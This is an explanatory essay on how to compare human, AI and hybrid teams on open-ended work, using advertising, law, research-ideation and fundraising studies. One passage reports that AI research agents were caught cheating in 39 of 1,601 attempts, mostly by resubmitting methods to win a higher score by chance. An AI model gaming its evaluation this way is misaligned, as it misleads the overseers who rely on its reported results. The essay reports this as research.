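# Fair comparisons of human, AI and hybrid teams on open-ended work

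## What is compared, and one example from advertising

A human-AI comparison on open-ended work is an experiment in which people, an AI system, and people working with an AI system all attempt the same task, and judges decide who did it best. Open-ended tasks, such as creating an advertising campaign, a new product idea, a company strategy or a research proposal, have many acceptable answers and no answer key. Companies run these experiments to decide how to staff such work, while researchers want to learn what AI adds to it and takes away from it.

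Experimenters call each condition in a comparison an arm. In the human-only arm, people work without AI. In the AI-only arm, an AI system does the work, although someone still has to set it up, give it the task and collect the output. In the hybrid arm, one or more people work with an AI system on the same piece of work. All three arms receive the same brief, the document that tells a team what to make, for whom and within what limits, and the same panel of judges scores all three results. Otherwise, an easier brief or a more generous panel could explain a win. If the arms also had similar time, money and information, any remaining difference should come from who did the work.

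A campaign to sell holidays has no answer key. Any two markers who properly use the key to a mathematics test arrive at the same total, but one advertising team may write a joke about packing and another a quiet film about a first trip abroad, and both may be good. The best entry may even be one that the writer of the brief never imagined, which no key drawn up beforehand could have credited. So somebody has to judge the work, and since opinions differ, the outcome depends on the judges as well as on the teams. One could instead launch every campaign and count the bookings, but that takes longer and costs much more. Software can take over the judging, but it does not remove the need for it. *Evaluating the creativity of AI systems*, from the advertising group WPP, describes a system that ranks the creativity of AI in advertising using a "squad" of AI sub-agents, each of which applies a different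 technique from creativity research or brand strategy, and people still had to choose those techniques.

### Measuring the size of a difference

Judges usually give scores, and a gap between two average scores is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary within each group. Suppose twenty human-only teams and twenty hybrid teams each produce a campaign, and a panel scores every campaign from 1 to 10. The human-only campaigns average 6.0 and the hybrid campaigns 6.5. That half-point gap is very large if nearly all the campaigns within each group score within a tenth of a point of one another, but hard to notice if they range from 2 to 10.

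The effect size takes this into account by dividing the difference between the two averages by the spread of scores. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the average of its arm. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the effect size in the example is (6.5 − 6.0) / 1.0 = 0.5. With the same averages and a standard deviation of 2.0, it is 0.25. Because the division cancels out the points, a reader can compare an experiment scored from 1 to 10 with one scored from 1 to 5.

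Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's d. Hedges' g is the same ratio, reduced slightly because d tends to come out too large when there are few teams. In the example, which has twenty teams in each arm, the correction reduces 0.5 to about 0.49. With five teams in each, it would reduce it to about 0.45.

If the scores in both arms follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen hybrid team beats a randomly chosen human-only team about 64 times in 100, so the human-only team still wins more than a third of the time.

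### Two questions about a hybrid team

Three arms allow an experimenter to ask two things about the hybrid team:

- Augmentation: does the hybrid team do better than people working without AI?
- Synergy: does the hybrid team do better than its better member, meaning whichever of the human side alone and the AI alone scores higher?

If twenty AI-only entries joined the example and averaged 7.0, the hybrid teams, at 6.5, would show augmentation but no synergy, because they would score higher than people alone and lower than AI alone. That result would please an employer deciding whether to buy the AI system, but not one who wanted to know whether people add anything to the system's work. An experiment without an AI-only arm can test only for augmentation, so it cannot answer the second employer's question.

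### The Ogilvy and Lloyds test

In November 2025 Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, and Ogilvy, an advertising agency owned by WPP, presented the results of a contest between human, AI and hybrid teams. The fullest written account is *Six key takeaways from a masked AI vs human test*, from the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), the trade body of British agencies. The idea began at a lunch where a waiter offered Pepsi Max instead of Diet Coke, and Suresh Balaji, the chief marketing officer of Lloyds, wondered whether he could taste the difference. He and David Golding, a senior planner at Ogilvy, moved from masked taste tests to the question of whether people could tell AI's creative work from a human's. They named the contest an "AI Turing Test", after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine passes if an interrogator cannot tell its conversation from a person's.

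The brief was to create a full-funnel campaign for a new Lloyds travel-booking service. A full-funnel campaign covers every stage from a customer first hearing of a product to buying it, and this one included strategy, messaging and creative work. Three teams worked in parallel, isolated from one another. They all received the same brand guidelines, product details and audience research.

The human-only team was a traditional creative team. The hybrid team used AI to explore ideas, generate options and test messages. Prompt engineers, who specialise in writing instructions for AI systems, ran the AI-only arm through WPP Open, WPP's own AI platform, with minimal human creative input. Golding told the IPA that there were well-run meetings and a panel of judges, and that the agency filmed everything. He joked that the comparison was done "as scientifically as you can in an agency".

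Balaji gave further details in a talk at the *Financial Times*'s Global Banking Summit. Sword, in *How Lloyds Banking Group teamed up with Rory Sutherland*, reports from the talk that the AI-only arm consisted of 50 specialised agents (AI programs that carry out a task over many steps) and that the rules barred the human-only team from using even Google. He also describes the task a little differently, as designing a travel-booking feature for the Lloyds app. A campaign and an app feature have to be judged differently, though the two descriptions may well overlap. Ed Turner, head of strategy at Ogilvy One, told the IPA that one of the AI's findings had fed into both creative ideas and product development.

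The organisers unveiled the work at an IPA breakfast on 13 November, which the IPA's *Pushing Boundaries* (2025) advertised as a session with speakers from both companies. They first showed the audience the three strategies and asked which one was entirely AI's. The votes split, and people were unsure. The IPA takes this as a sign of AI's growing ability in strategy, but it gives no vote counts. Pure guessing would have put about a third of the votes on each strategy, and the votes could also have split if a fair number of people had recognised the AI's work. The audience then saw the visuals and could generally tell which came from humans, which from AI and which from the mixture.

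The organisers concluded that the hybrid team had won overall on quality. They said the AI-only team was quick to find patterns in research but did badly at imagery, humour and emotional nuance. Turner's favourite example of a pattern it found was that people have on average twelve browser tabs open when they book a holiday. Sword reports Balaji's complaint that it could not manage "British charm". The organisers said the human-only team did better creatively but could not produce work at scale. In the hybrid team, they said, the AI challenged assumptions, settled arguments without anyone's ego getting in the way, and sometimes prompted the people. Members of that team also said the novelty made the work more playful, an advantage that may fade once the arrangement is routine.

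This is a claim of synergy, the stronger of the two possible findings, because the hybrid team is said to have beaten both the human team and the AI alone. Balaji's later account supports only augmentation, meaning that the hybrid team beat the human team. Holliday's *AI Could Shatter Trust in Advertising (What’s Left of it)* quotes him telling an industry conference in 2026 that Lloyds gave the brief to an AI-plus-human team and to a human team, and that the first was the winning combination. This account leaves out the AI-only arm, so it doesn't show whether the AI would have done as well unaided.

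### What the published accounts leave out

None of Ogilvy, WPP or Lloyds appears to have published a full report of the test. The public information comes from the organisers' talks and interviews and from the trade press, and nearly everyone quoted on the result works for Ogilvy or Lloyds. Ogilvy sells the work of people who use its parent company's AI platform, so it has an obvious interest in finding that people with AI do best. The finding may still be right, but readers need the details to judge it.

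The first missing detail is who the judges were. The IPA mentions a panel but not its members or its size. Backbase, a banking-software company, names one judge, Rory Sutherland, in the notes to a podcast interview, *The UK's largest fintech transformation with Lloyds Banking Group's Suresh Balaji* (2026). Sutherland is known for his writing on behavioural economics and is the long-standing vice chairman of Ogilvy's British business. Sword names him as one of the bank's partners in setting up the experiment. Whether the other judges came from the agency, the bank or outside is unknown. Advertising veterans, bank customers and the client's own managers might each have preferred a different campaign, and which of these groups should decide is a separate question.

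It is also unclear whether the judges knew which team had made each piece of work. The IPA's headline includes the word "masked" and Backbase calls the test a "blind experiment", but neither says whether this applied to the judges. The IPA describes masking only for the breakfast audience, and the organisers asked that audience to spot the AI's work, not to say which work was best. A person can recognise an AI-made image and still prefer it, or fail to recognise it and dislike it. The audience did recognise the AI's visuals, so the judges probably could too, whether or not anyone had told them. This leaves open how much that knowledge would affect their scores.

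The organisers also published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the hybrid team won by or whether the judges agreed with one another. The judging criteria are missing too, and they could have decided the result. The organisers said the AI-only arm led on research and the human-only arm on creative quality, so a scoresheet weighted mostly towards insight might have put the AI-only arm first, while one weighted mostly towards brand tone might have favoured the human-only arm. Readers can't tell from "overall" what weighting the panel used, if it used one.

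The time and money each team spent are also missing, although companies buy AI largely to save both. The available accounts of speed conflict, and none is a measurement. Balaji said at the 2026 conference that AI was faster at research and at reaching creative ideas. At the IPA event, according to the IPA's *The new agency-client contract*, he expected campaign cycles to shrink from six to eight weeks to one week. But Turner said that AI alone does not guarantee speed, and the organisers had to postpone one meeting because the AI agents were taking longer than expected. If the hybrid team spent twice as many hours on the brief as the human-only team, the extra hours could explain its win as well as the AI could.

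The ban on Google also makes the human-only team weaker than one an agency would actually use, since professional creative teams look things up. The hybrid team's advantage would then come partly from access to information that people ordinarily have without AI. The AI-only arm has the opposite problem because it had human operators, whose "minimal" creative input could mean typing a few instructions or selecting heavily among drafts. Both arms need clear definitions before a comparison with the hybrid team means much.

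The accounts also do not include customers' responses to any of the three campaigns, so they do not show whether customers shared the panel's preference.

Finally, there was only one team in each arm. With a single score per arm, there is no spread within the arm to divide by, so nobody could calculate an effect size even from the panel's scoresheets. It is also impossible to separate the effect of how a team worked from the talent of its members. If the best art director happened to be on the hybrid team, that alone could have produced the same verdict.

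## The case for panels of experts who judge blind

The published accounts of the Ogilvy and Lloyds test leave out most of what a reader would want to know about its judges. Psychologists who study creativity have had a standard for such panels since the 1980s. They hold that when there is no answer key, the best available measure of quality is agreement among people who know the field, as long as each judges alone and without knowing who made the work.

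Someone who has worked in advertising for years has seen much of what agencies have already tried, so she can tell a new idea from one that only looks new to an outsider. She has also seen plausible plans fail. Her taste may still be peculiar, so one expert is not enough. But if ten such people all put the same campaign near the top, without discussing it or knowing who made it, neither a persuasive colleague nor the maker's reputation can explain their agreement. The remaining explanations are the work itself and the professional training the ten have in common. Defenders of expert panels accept either explanation, because they take a field's shared standard to be what quality means in that field. Critics object that a profession can share a fashion or a blind spot as easily as a standard.

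### The consensual assessment technique

The psychologist Teresa Amabile (1982), in *Social psychology of creativity*, turned this reasoning into a procedure, the consensual assessment technique. She proposed that a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree it is. Under this definition, the panel's agreement is the criterion for creativity rather than an estimate of some truer measure.

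To compare the forty holiday campaigns from the earlier example, twenty by human-only teams and twenty by hybrid teams, the researcher recruits judges who have experience making or commissioning advertising. She removes the makers' names from the campaigns. She asks each judge to rely on their own sense of creativity, because judges given a definition could agree simply because they were all applying hers. For the same reason, the judges do not train together, discuss the campaigns or see one another's scores.

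Each judge then rates the campaigns in a different random order. Judges tire, and an ordinary campaign looks worse right after a brilliant one, but with separate orders these effects fall on different campaigns for different judges and largely cancel out. The judges rate the campaigns relative to one another, because all forty might get a 2 if measured against the best advertising ever made. Finally, the researcher checks that the judges agree closely enough and averages their scores for each campaign.

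Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, summarise how researchers apply these rules. Panels have between two and forty judges, about ten on average, and use a scale of at least three points. Researchers check agreement with Cronbach's alpha or the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variation in scores that comes from the work and not from differences between judges. A value of 0.7 is conventionally acceptable, and studies often report values between 0.7 and 0.9. The paper also describes an experiment with 90 poems that gives some support to the requirement of experience. Judges without expertise tended to rank work from an unfiltered amateur website above work from *Poetry* magazine.

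Averaging experts' marks matters because even experts differ a good deal from one another. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading written legal answers, reports that when 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide, the reliability of a single professor's marks was only .58 (ICC).

### Pairwise comparison

When judges score work, one judge's 7 may be another's 5. In pairwise comparison, a judge sees two pieces of work side by side and says which is better, without scoring either. Judges who would give different scores may still make the same choice. However, the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of entries. Forty campaigns make 780 possible pairs, and a panel that spent ten minutes on each would need 130 hours to judge them all once.

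Researchers avoid most of that labour with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that estimates a full ranking from a sample of the pairs. Every competitor gets one number, its strength, and the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Two equally strong competitors each win half the time.

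Suppose judges compare hybrid campaigns with human-only campaigns 100 times and prefer the hybrid one 75 times. They also compare AI-only campaigns with human-only campaigns 100 times and prefer the AI-only one 60 times. Only differences between strengths matter, so the researcher can set the human-only strength at 0. The hybrid arm won at odds of 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, so its strength is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The AI-only arm won at odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, so its strength is about 0.41. The formula then gives 1 / (1 + e^(0.41 − 1.10)), or about 0.67, so the hybrid campaigns should beat the AI-only campaigns in about 67 of 100 comparisons, although no judge ever compared the two. With real data, in which many pairs overlap, a computer searches for the strengths that make all the judges' choices together most probable.

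Inferring how two arms compare from how each fares against a third works only if quality can be measured on a single scale. Judges may prefer a funny campaign to a moving one, the moving one to a clever one, and the clever one to the funny one, and no set of strength scores can reproduce this cycle. An experimenter who wants to know whether a hybrid team beats its better member should therefore have judges compare those two arms directly.

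### Law professors choose between answers

Legal argument suits this approach because two lawyers can reach opposite conclusions and both argue well. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen professors from fourteen American law schools, all of whom taught contract law from the same textbook. The professors wrote questions like those first-year students ask after class, and the researchers selected forty, ten each on particular cases or statutes, doctrine, hypothetical situations and policy. In one hypothetical, a person offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then withdraws the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there.

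Each professor answered ten questions that others had written, spending about three minutes on each and usually doing no research. Two Google systems answered all forty questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, which could draw on the textbook. The researchers told both systems to write answers about as long as the professors', and standardized the formatting. The professors then judged pairs of unlabelled answers, never including their own. They chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give to a student, with no ties allowed. They made 2,918 choices, some between two AI answers.

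The professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75.33% of the time, and each of the sixteen judges chose the AI's answer at least 56% of the time. The AI's advantage was almost as large on hypotheticals and policy questions as on questions about what a case or statute contains. On average, the judges flagged 12.06% of professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 3.53% of the AI's. Longer answers won more often, but the AI won more often than length and other features of style could predict, so Salinas and colleagues infer that content accounts for some of the preference. Because of the three-minute limit, the results may not show what the professors could have written with more time.

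The results also show the limits of a single scale of strength. Gemini won 75.92% of its contests with professors, and NotebookLM won 74.75%. If we treat the professors as a single competitor, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from those figures that Gemini would beat NotebookLM about 52 times in 100, but Gemini won about 60 in 100 of their direct contests. When Salinas and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to every comparison, the best professor ranked second, between the two AI systems.

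For defenders of expert panels, the more important finding is that the professors usually agreed with one another. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* quotes Sarath Sanga, a Yale professor and co-author of the study, as saying, "Two opposing arguments can both be good." Sanga and his colleagues wanted to know whether lawyers nonetheless share an unwritten professional standard. Among the pairs of Gemini and professor answers that at least two judges had seen, they measured how often two judges made the same choice. The rate was about 0.77 for policy questions, 0.68 for cases and statutes, and 0.65 for doctrine and for hypotheticals. These rates were mostly well above the lowest agreement arithmetically possible given how often the judges chose the AI, so the researchers concluded that a shared standard exists.

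Two judges who each choose the AI's answer 76 times in 100 must agree at least 52 times, but that minimum is a low bar because they would agree so rarely only if they disagreed as often as possible. If they shared nothing but a liking for AI answers and otherwise chose at random, they would agree about 64 times in 100 (0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24). Agreement on policy questions is well above that level, which is striking because they have the least determinate answers. Agreement on doctrine and hypotheticals is barely above it. The study therefore gives good evidence of a shared standard on policy and rather thin evidence elsewhere.

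The professors judged in August 2025. Salinas and colleagues used an AI judge, Llama-4 Maverick, to cover later systems. It matched the professors' majority choice about as often as the most typical professor did. Every AI system it judged ranked above the professors' average.

### GDPval and work that takes a day

The answers in the law study ran to about ninety words, and a professor could compare two of them in 45 seconds. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project, applied the same format to professional work that takes an average of seven hours. The researchers hired people with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, across 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The products include reports, spreadsheets, slide decks and design files.

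For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation graded the work. Each grader saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and explained the ranking in writing. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each AI system made three attempts at each task and three graders assessed each attempt, so one system required 1,980 comparisons. Judging the pairs one by one would take about 2,000 hours of experts' time, which few experimenters can afford. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time.

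In October 2025 the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human expert. A system as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50%, because ties count in its favour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard also gives the share of outright wins. That share is safer to quote for claims that AI has overtaken professionals.

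The experts' written explanations provide information that sales figures could not. Patwardhan and colleagues learned from them that Claude did best on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on accuracy. The most common reason for preferring the human's work was that the AI had not fully followed the instructions.

### Ideas from human teams and AI teams

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams, unlike the law study and *GDPval*, and used scores instead of pairwise comparisons. The researchers recruited 462 people, just over half of them students, and formed 114 teams of three or six. Each team had up to 12 minutes for each of three problems and submitted one idea per problem, which yielded 341 usable ideas.

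Two of the six problems concerned society (plastic waste and unequal education), two concerned business (fragile supply chains and staff who leave), and two were fanciful, including a pandemic that spreads whenever someone says "sorry". The fanciful ones made it less likely that an AI system could simply repeat something from its training data. Teams of three or six AI agents discussed the same problems and produced 4,541 ideas. Hu and colleagues ran these teams under 71 set-ups, which varied the team size, the personalities assigned to the agents and the rules of discussion. The experiment did not include hybrid teams.

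Before the judging, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea, human or AI, as a plain third-person description of under 100 words, to try to keep the style from revealing the source. Five trained judges then scored all the ideas, mixed together, from 1 to 10 for novelty and for usefulness. Hu and colleagues rescaled the scores within each problem to run from 0 to 1, and multiplied novelty by usefulness to get creativity. An idea therefore has to do reasonably well on both to get a high creativity score. One that scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for usefulness gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 on each gets 0.25.

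The AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, an effect size (d) of 1.50. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a random AI idea would beat a random human idea about 86 times in 100. The AI teams scored higher on all six problems, and adding novelty to usefulness instead of multiplying them still gave an effect size of 1.37. Nearly all of the gap came from novelty, where the AI teams averaged 0.532 and the human teams 0.309. The two groups were about level on usefulness, at 0.583 for the AI teams and 0.569 for the human teams. Single AI agents averaged between 0.253 and 0.306 depending on the model, well above the human teams, so the AI's lead did not depend on teamwork among agents.

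The best AI idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48, but the AI side had thirteen times as many ideas and therefore many more chances at an exceptional one. A fairer comparison is the score that only the top 5% of each group exceeded, which was 0.47 for AI and 0.31 for people. When Hu and colleagues listed the ten most creative ideas for each problem, AI ideas filled all sixty places. Human teams supplied about 7% of the ideas, yet they had 12 of the 60 most novel and 15 of the 60 most useful. Their ideas rarely ranked high on both, and an idea needs both to get a high creativity score because the score multiplies novelty by usefulness.

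Hu and colleagues say they followed Amabile's technique, but they also call their procedure "Consensual Assessment Technique-style", which is more accurate. They kept the anonymity, the separate scoring and the averaging. But they told the judges what to score and combined the results with their own formula, whereas Amabile would have let each judge rely on their own sense of creativity. The judges also scored 80 practice ideas for each problem and met in calibration sessions to agree on what the scores should mean. Hu and colleagues describe the judges as trained but don't mention any experience with supply chains or schools. All five judges gave two scores to each of about 5,000 ideas, so they probably got tired, and because they all worked in the same random order, their tiredness may have affected the same ideas.

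These changes do not obviously favour the AI, since the judges applied the same habits to every idea, and the gap is too large and consistent to be explained by fatigue. But they do change what the judges' agreement means. The ICC for the panel's averaged scores was high, at 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness. In Amabile's method, such figures would suggest that judges working independently saw the same thing in the work. After calibration sessions, some of the agreement must come from what the judges had learned to call novel and useful.

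### What a panel can and cannot show

Defenders say a panel can rank the works in front of it by the standards of people like its members. Who those members are therefore matters. Salinas and colleagues invited all sixty professors who had recently taught from their textbook, and sixteen took part. Of the sixteen, 38% taught at one of the fourteen top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of all sixty. The researchers accept that they measured this group's standard and that other law teachers may hold a different one.

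A ranking also cannot show whether any of the work is good enough, because a judge who must choose between two poor answers still picks a winner. The scores of Hu and colleagues have the same limit. Their 0.297 is a position between the worst and best ideas in their own collection, so it cannot be compared with a score from another study. The law professors' option to flag harmful answers is an easy partial remedy, since it sets a minimum standard that does not depend on the rival answer.

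Averages also hide disagreement among judges, which matters for creative work. A campaign that half the panel loves and half detests can get the same average as one that everyone finds acceptable. Salinas and colleagues told their judges that an even split of votes would show that two answers were effectively indistinguishable, but a pair that sharply divided the panel could produce the same split. *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, a commentary on the study, adds that some of the best teaching departs from the consensus, and that a system that reliably captures that consensus could make teaching more uniform. Defenders of expert panels can reply that Amabile's procedure includes a check on agreement for this reason, and that researchers can reveal divisive entries by publishing the spread of scores along with the average.

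A panel also cannot show what effect the work has when people use it. The professors said which answer they would rather give a student, but nobody measured whether the student would have learned more from it. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials in real courses.

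## The case for judging work by its results

People who distrust expert panels see the gap from the law study in every contest decided by a panel. In their view, the panel measures how good work looks, while clients pay for what happens when someone uses it. An expert who scores a holiday campaign or a research proposal in advance is predicting whether it will sell holidays or produce a finding, and only the outcome can show whether that prediction was right.

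Agreement among the judges does not resolve this objection, because experts who all overrate confident prose will agree with one another. A critic can even accept Amabile's definition of creativity and still argue that the work should be judged by sales because that is what the client wanted.

The objection has more force when AI makes some of the work. When people made all of it, polish took effort, and someone who made that effort had often thought about the content too, so judges had some reason to treat polish as a sign of quality. A language model can produce polished work whether or not the content is good. People also rate ideas more highly when the descriptions use more words, as Kornish and Jones (2021) showed in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*. If one arm writes longer descriptions, a panel may prefer its ideas for a reason unrelated to how they would turn out.

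### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Three Stanford researchers, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), tested this directly in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having people carry out research ideas from an earlier study of theirs. In that study, specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had scored the ideas without knowing whether they came from experts or from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The specialists gave the AI's ideas higher scores.

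Forty-three researchers each took on one idea, 19 of which came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers chose their preferred topics, but the organisers picked the idea at random and did not reveal its source. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the papers and code, with four or five reviewers for each project.

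| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. The human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed, while the AI's ideas lost between one and two points on each.

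The early scores were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would succeed. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after was 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. For excitement about the AI's ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to disappoint, although with 24 ideas that could be chance.

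Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out what had changed. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work when scoring them. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had, and also noticed weak experiments and missing comparisons. One AI idea called for a dataset that does not exist. Another had impressed reviewers with a plan to have native speakers rate the output, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer criticised the project for lacking human evaluation. Six AI ideas and no human ones lost a human evaluation in this way. When the researchers excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

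The study gives good evidence that the AI's lead disappeared, and much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better. When each idea counts once, none of the differences after the experiments is statistically significant. People spent less time carrying out the AI's ideas than the human ones, 94 hours on average against 113, though reviewers rated the two groups about equally on their code and faithfulness to the original idea. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and newer AI systems may propose better ones. The final measure was still a panel's score, although this panel saw the experimental results.

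### Advertisements with real audiences

Clicks show how an advertisement's audience responds, without relying on a panel of judges. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and the pairs made 11,024 in total. No one worked alone, so the study compares hybrid pairs with human pairs.

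A separate group of 1,168 members of the public rated the advertisements from 1 to 7 on the text, the image and how likely they were to click. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks.

The raters preferred the hybrid pairs' text by 0.32 points and the human pairs' images by 0.14. They said they were equally likely to click on either group's work, and the real audience clicked on both at about the same rate, so neither measure showed a winner.

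Ratings and results agreed less closely on what makes an advertisement work. Each extra point in the text rating was associated with about 3.5% more clicks per showing. Higher text ratings were also associated with more time spent reading the report afterwards, although that link was no longer statistically significant when every visit had equal weight. Image ratings did not predict the click rate. Better images seemed to lower the cost per click, but the effect was not statistically significant.

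The tie in clicks is also rather imprecise. The average advertisement drew fewer than four clicks, so chance played a large part. The uncertainty Ju and Aral report is compatible with the hybrid pairs' work getting anywhere from about 6% fewer clicks to about 4% more. The raters' preference for the hybrid pairs' text should have led to about 1% more clicks (0.32 points at 3.5% a point). An experimenter comparing the two arms' clicks would need roughly 157,000 clicks per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. At the experiment's average of $7.53 a click, that would cost more than $2 million.

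### Donations and safety benchmarks

Fundraising is open-ended work because there are many ways to ask for money, but the sum raised is easy to count. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All the conversations took place by text, and afterwards each potential donor could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

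Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Participants also rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, so the AI did better on both ratings and donations. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new chance to donate. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable by then, so an organiser who measured results only at that point would have declared a tie.

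AI safety research can also be judged by its results when a failure is understood well enough to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce alignment failures, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions, for example by deceiving or flattering users. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on the same problem and supplied 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures studied. The team implemented these ideas and tested them the same way as the agents' methods.

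The team used each method to train a small AI model, then ran it on three to five public tests of the failure in question. A method's score on each test was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that made no progress on even one test scored zero. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities also failed. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

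That contest had an objective measure but was still not quite even, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the researchers could not. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts at each failure, compared with about four human ideas. Even if every attempt were equally good, chance alone would put the best of 150 about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about 1.0. The agents' gains were not all luck, because their top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a further test that the agents never saw. But the measured margin probably overstates their advantage over the researchers.

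A measurable target also encourages cheating. A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly when an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a method that the team reported.

In a side experiment, the team ran extra agents that could use only methods an AI judge considered novel. The winning methods scored much higher on novelty than the human ideas. In a separate audit of the trained models' behaviour, the novel method was much better than the usual one at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing flattery, so a high novelty score was not a reliable guide to results here. This matters for judging by panel because novelty accounted for nearly all of the AI's lead in the contest between human and AI teams that Hu and colleagues ran.

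### Whether early ratings predict the market

Before AI entered these contests, researchers had asked whether early ratings predict success. Kornish and Ulrich (2014), in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, had consumers and experts rate the original ideas for 160 household products sold by Quirky, a company that developed ideas sent in by the public, then compared the ratings with sales. An idea that consumers rated one standard deviation higher sold about 50% more, and panels of only 20 consumers gave reliable predictions. Bettencourt (2017), in *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?*, a digest of the study for marketers, adds that the experts' ratings predicted sales less well than the consumers' and did poorly on the number of units sold, which the researchers had asked the experts to forecast.

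A 50% gain can go with a modest correlation, because some products sell many times more than others. For example, if a product one standard deviation above the typical one sells four times as much, a 50% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The ratings might have predicted sales better across a wider range of ideas. Quirky picked its products from more than a hundred submissions a week, so the weakest ideas never reached its shop, and differences among the remaining ideas are harder to predict.

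*Wisdom or Madness?* (Mollick and Nanda, 2016) has the same problem. It compared the judgments of a panel of theatre experts with those of the crowd on the largest crowdfunding website. The two mostly agreed on which plays deserved money, and where they disagreed, the crowd was usually more generous. Plays chosen only by the crowd turned out no worse than plays chosen by both, so among plays the crowd liked, the experts' approval did not help predict the outcome. But a play that the experts liked and the crowd refused would often never have been staged, so it would have no outcome to compare.

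### What defenders of panels reply

Defenders of panels can point out that most organisations cannot wait for results or afford to collect them. The Stanford study used about 4,400 hours of skilled work to learn how 43 ideas turned out, and those ideas were small enough to finish in three months. A brand strategy may take years to show its effect.

Money and luck also shape results. X's advertising system determines who sees each advertisement, partly based on how much the advertiser spends. Ju and Aral had to adjust for spending, and they describe their findings as conditional on the platform's algorithms. A mediocre campaign with a large budget can outsell a good one with a small budget, and a rival's price cut can reduce sales from either.

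Strategies often can't be compared by their results. A company that receives three strategies adopts one and never learns what the other two would have earned. The one it adopts produces a single outcome, which depends on the economy and competitors as well as the plan. Unfunded research proposals usually produce no results.

Judging work by its results can also reward the wrong thing. In their experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion depended on how many checkable claims a persuader made, and that the number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor. Listeners could not tell the difference, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied. If work is judged by how many minds it changes, a false claim counts for as much as a true one, whereas an expert with time to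 check the facts would mark the false claim down.

### When a weak panel still picks the right arm

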